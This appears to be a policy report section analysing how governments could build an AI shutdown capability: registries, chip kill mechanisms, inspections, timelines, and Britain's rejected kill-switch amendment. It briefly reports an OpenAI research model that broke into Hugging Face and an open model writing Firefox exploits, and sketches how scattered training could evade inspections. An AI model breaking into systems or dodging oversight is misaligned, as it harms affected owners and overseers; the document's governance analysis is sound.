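Congress could fix the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing with one sentence, but other parts of an off switch need factories, inspectors or cooperation from foreign governments. Barnett and colleagues argue that the infrastructure has to exist before anyone needs it, and that tracking AI chips will get harder if governments wait. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make its AI companies slow down today with essentially no further preparation. Both could be right, because a crude pause in one country needs little more than an order, while a halt that rival countries can check needs equipment and institutions that don't exist yet.

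### From a letter to a new chip

The table shows how long each component would take, using the plans' own estimates where they give them.

| Component | Lead time | Earliest date if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to American companies to stop improving frontier models | Very little | Early 2027 |
| Shutdown rules under the AI Kill Switch Act | 90 days after the Act becomes law | Spring 2027 |
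| Registration of large training runs (*Keep the Future Human*) | About a year | End of 2027 |
| Monitoring of clusters above 100 H100s (MIRI's draft) | 100 days after the agreement takes effect | Depends on the agreement |
| Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s (MIRI's draft) | Two years after the agreement takes effect | Depends on the agreement |
| Operating licences added to existing chips by an update | Up to a year | End of 2027 |
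| New chips that resist a well-funded attacker (CNAS) | 18 months to four years | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 |
| International body | Depends on negotiations | Unknown |

Legal powers can be the fastest component or one of the slowest. The Commerce Department's letter took two Anthropic models offline within hours. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and laws that governments oppose may never pass.

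A government could compile a first registry quickly by asking five large technology companies for their inventories, which would cover most of the world's AI compute. Geographic concentration would also help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining owners would take much longer to find, and some would be hiding.

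Checking compliance inside American companies might not need new equipment either. Lifland and colleagues would prefer auditors with extensive access, but suggest that whistleblower interviews and protections could be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Relying on whistleblowers would save months, but it would not reassure the United States about China, where employees would take a much greater risk by talking to foreign inspectors.

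The lead times for the slowest components also begin only when someone starts work on them. If leading firms had started developing tamper-resistant chips when CNAS made its estimate in 2024, the chips would be ready by 2028 even at the slow end of its range. These chips are still mostly designs, so most of that lead time remains.

The international body's start date is the hardest to predict. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Its four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but none limits training. Even if the talks succeeded, governments would have to negotiate a body with the power to halt frontier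 AI.

### Replacing the world's AI chips

Suppose that from today every new AI chip contains a mechanism that can switch it off, and that the world's total AI computing power doubles every nine months. After 18 months, the total will be four times as large, and three quarters of it will be in new chips with the mechanism. The other quarter, equal to the world's entire stock at the start, will be in older chips without it.

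In general, if the stock doubles every *d* months, the share with the mechanism after *t* months is 1 − 2^(−t/d). The formula assumes that:

- every chip designer complies from the first day;
- nobody removes or breaks the mechanism;
- all the older chips stay in use.

The first assumption is demanding because Nvidia's compliance alone would not be enough. Shipments of the chips Broadcom supplies for Google reached the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Huawei, which makes AI chips in China, would also have to comply.

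The nine-month figure also needs correcting, because it describes chip sales rather than the total stock. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which has the latest estimate for the total, puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold a year. That means a doubling every 8.7 months, so the correction hardly changes the answer.

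Earlier estimates of growth were higher. Epoch AI found that the stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The last row of the table shows a scenario in which growth slows sharply.

| Yearly growth of total stock | Doubling time | Share with the mechanism after 18 months | Time to reach 90% |
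|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (the nine-month assumption) | 9 months | 75% | 30 months |
| 2.6-fold (Li) | 8.7 months | 76% | 29 months |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI, for 2025) | 7.6 months | 81% | 25 months |
| 3.3-fold (Emberson) | 7 months | 83% | 23 months |
| 1.5-fold (illustration) | 20.5 months | 46% | 68 months |

Fast growth improves the percentages, but the number of older chips is the same in every row, and for a halt that number matters more than the share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026. At Li's rate, it would now be about 36 million. If 1% of those chips were outside control, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over three days, assuming each performs 10^15 operations per second.

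At 2.6-fold annual growth, the stock of chips increases by about 8% a month, so each month of delay currently adds another three million H100 equivalents without the mechanism. If chips with the mechanism go on sale in two years, the stock without it will by then be almost seven times as large as today's. The new chips will take another 29 months to make up 90% of the total.

Better methods also make the leftover chips more useful. If training efficiency triples each year, then after 18 months the same chips could do work that would need about five times as many today.

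Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. If all of that gain came from newer hardware, the older chips would provide only about 10% of that capacity after 18 months, compared with 24% of raw computing power. A mechanism in new chips would then give governments control over large-scale use of agents sooner than over training.

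Plans that rely on hardware also need a way to deal with chips that already exist. Some chips could accept a firmware update, but smugglers and hostile governments would refuse it. Governments could move the remaining chips into monitored buildings or switch them off. Waiting for them to wear out is less promising, because unlocked chips would become more valuable once new ones were locked, giving their owners a good reason to keep them running.

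This problem affects MIRI's draft agreement less, since inspectors can monitor old and new chips alike. *Keep the Future Human* and the Pause Button depend more on features inside the chip. Governments also cannot easily combine chip replacement with a Chip Production Moratorium, because replacing unlocked chips requires making new locked ones.

### One year or five

In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

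If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, governments have time for orders, registries and perhaps firmware updates, but not for a new generation of chips. Even if every chip sold from today had the mechanism, only about 62% of the world's computing power would have it by the end of 2027.

Sentinel's earlier date of 2031 would leave more time. If the new chips went on sale in mid-2028, at the fast end of the estimates, they would make up 90% of the total by late 2030. At the slow end, they would not reach that share until mid-2033. Hardware controls would therefore arrive in time only if AI progressed more slowly than forecasters now expect and chip development went well. Someone who thinks the danger is ten years away could worry less about both conditions, provided the work started soon.

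Some evidence supports the shorter dates. Epoch AI reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. Researchers are therefore using AI much more, but the spending doesn't measure how much faster their research is going. The AI Futures Project's estimates have also changed a lot. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029. A forecast that changes this much in one update could change again, in either direction.

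The case for cheap preparation doesn't depend on knowing when it might be needed. A list of large clusters would be worth having even if there were only a one-in-ten chance of needing it within two years. Timing matters much more for expensive measures, such as closing chip factories or making companies stop training.

Waiting for a clear sign before preparing would use up much of the available time. Lifland and colleagues assume, for illustration, that if development continued at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A government that began preparing at the first milestone would have time to build a registry and inspect large data centres before the second, but not to develop secure chips and replace the old ones.

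### Crude measures now, or a ban now

People who expect dangerous AI soon still disagree about what to do first. The AI Futures Project would start with crude measures because they are available. Lifland and colleagues suggest skipping the full pause and adopting a more selective rule if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away. Under their plan, expecting those capabilities sooner is therefore a reason to accept a cruder measure.

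They expect limiting research to a fixed share of compute to gain time mostly while AI is still relatively weak. But extra time would be worth more later, when the risk of going too fast is higher and stronger models could help with safety research. They want preparation to continue during any early pause because it would make pacing more effective and reduce its downsides.

Supporters of a ban would begin with the law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would prohibit anyone in Britain from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international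 agreement through the G20.

Sobel accepts in PoliticsHome that the bill may not produce an international agreement by itself, but says it would force the government to face the threat. Sobel also cites Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.

The argument for banning superintelligence first is that if it could arrive within two years, somebody may build it while governments wait for reliable verification. But a ban on something nobody has built gives a regulator little to check. An auditor can see whether a company is using all its compute to serve customers, but would have to predict whether an unfinished model will become superintelligent.

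The disagreement is partly about what a law can do before anyone can verify compliance. Such a law could deter a company with lawyers, investors and thousands of employees, but probably not a secret government project. Barnett and colleagues, who want the capacity built first, warn that without significant effort now, a halt will be difficult later even if leaders want one. But a country could pass a ban and start a registry in the same month. Britain's size is a better reason than the missing capacity to doubt that its ban would achieve much alone.

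### Why Britain rejected a kill switch

Sobel had also worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister, as a last resort, order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

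Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made a similar point. He thinks the danger is close, but said that switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you" because superintelligence built in the United States would still overwhelm Britain. His objection is a reason to doubt that a British switch would protect the country from American superintelligence, and a reason to want controls in the United States.

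The compute figures support the government here. The United States and China together have about 82% of the computing power, so Britain has only part of the remaining 18%. Closing every British data centre would barely affect frontier development.

However, the government's answer deals less well with an emergency inside Britain. If a system running in a British data centre were attacking hospitals, a minister with the power to close that building could stop at least that copy, even if the same model were still available in Virginia. A broad power to close data centres would risk expensive mistakes, but the Cabinet Office's published objection was about effectiveness.

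It has since become more alarmed about AI, but no more favourable to a switch. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point". The first proposed guardrail includes being able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". The announcement did not explain how Britain would step in if a company refused to cooperate.

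The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel wanted to amend. It would bring data centres under stricter security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those rules would give officials some of the contacts and early warning they would need to use a shutdown power. The government has also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and strengthening defences. In September it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

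Sobel's two proposals could in principle become law without the government's support, but Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely do.

### Is a switch technically possible?

Some of the doubts are technical. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report on the British parliament's rejection of an AI off switch, says a national switch would not work unless AI providers and the whole infrastructure took part. Kay's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026), which covers California's plans, warns that an emergency switch might not be technically feasible.

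These doubts are much more justified for a model that anyone can download than for one that runs only on its developer's servers. They are overstated for the second kind, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, and OpenAI deactivated the research model that had broken into Hugging Face.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which are publicly available, trail the best closed models by only six to seven months in hacking ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

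A government that began preparing when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability might therefore have about half a year before a similar open model was released. It could issue an emergency order in that time, but Aguirre's registration system would take about twice as long. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting open releases and consider such limits essential to most plans. But a government can enforce them only on developers within its reach.

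Open weights are a more serious problem for a kill switch than for a halt on training. A halt would not recall GLM 5.3, but it would prevent the next, more capable model and leave open-weight developers without stronger closed models to learn from. A halt would not be enough if the public models were already dangerous.

Distributed training is mainly a problem for the inspections. Suppose a project spreads 9,000 H100s over 100 sites, 90 at each. Running at half speed, the chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 257 days. MIRI's cautious timetable covers clusters above 100 H100s by day 100 but leaves smaller ones until the second year, so the project could finish before inspectors reached any of its sites.

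Training a model across scattered sites would not be easy. The 9,000 chips would cost about $280 million at 2025 prices, and the largest models that startups have trained over the ordinary internet are far smaller than frontier ones. Sales records might also reveal the buyer, even if no single building looked suspicious. An early registry is therefore more valuable, because it could reveal a scattered project that satellites and data centre inspections would miss. A project using chips bought before the registry opened would be harder to catch.

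### An objection from 2023

In an online debate about pausing AI in 2023, one participant argued that nobody could monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it. A country or company that stopped alone would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. Companies might also claim to observe a voluntary six-month pause while continuing their work and releasing it slightly later.

The same participant still wanted governments to act at once by making developers register large models, enforcing existing laws and building the capacity to monitor AI. The participant also wanted every country to pass a law that, from 2025, would ban any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. The fixed date would have kept governments from postponing the decision while they argued about the details.

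The replies raised several difficulties:

- One reader objected that the argument mixed up two kinds of AI. A pause on frontier language models would not prevent harm from specialised systems, such as software that designs chemical weapons. The original participant answered that governments need to track compute for both.
- Another thought that strict enforcement of existing laws, including copyright and data protection, would already keep companies from developing frontier models.
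- A third asked how a moratorium could bind Iran, North Korea or Russia. The answer was that none of them made advanced AI chips or was close to the frontier, so controls on chips and cloud services could hold them back for years, though not for ever.
- A fourth strongly supported the automatic ban and wanted a compute limit that governments would adjust over time. This reader had the highest hopes for controls built into chips, but expected them to take several years even in the best case. If the important advances came from better algorithms, the reader warned, limits on compute might do little.

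The original objection is now weaker for a pause within the United States, because a few companies own most of the compute and Lifland and colleagues have described a pause that auditors could check by looking at how companies use their compute. The objection still applies to a worldwide pause. The 2025 deadline passed without such an international regulator, and three years after the debate, Ansari still rated most of the chip controls as needing research.
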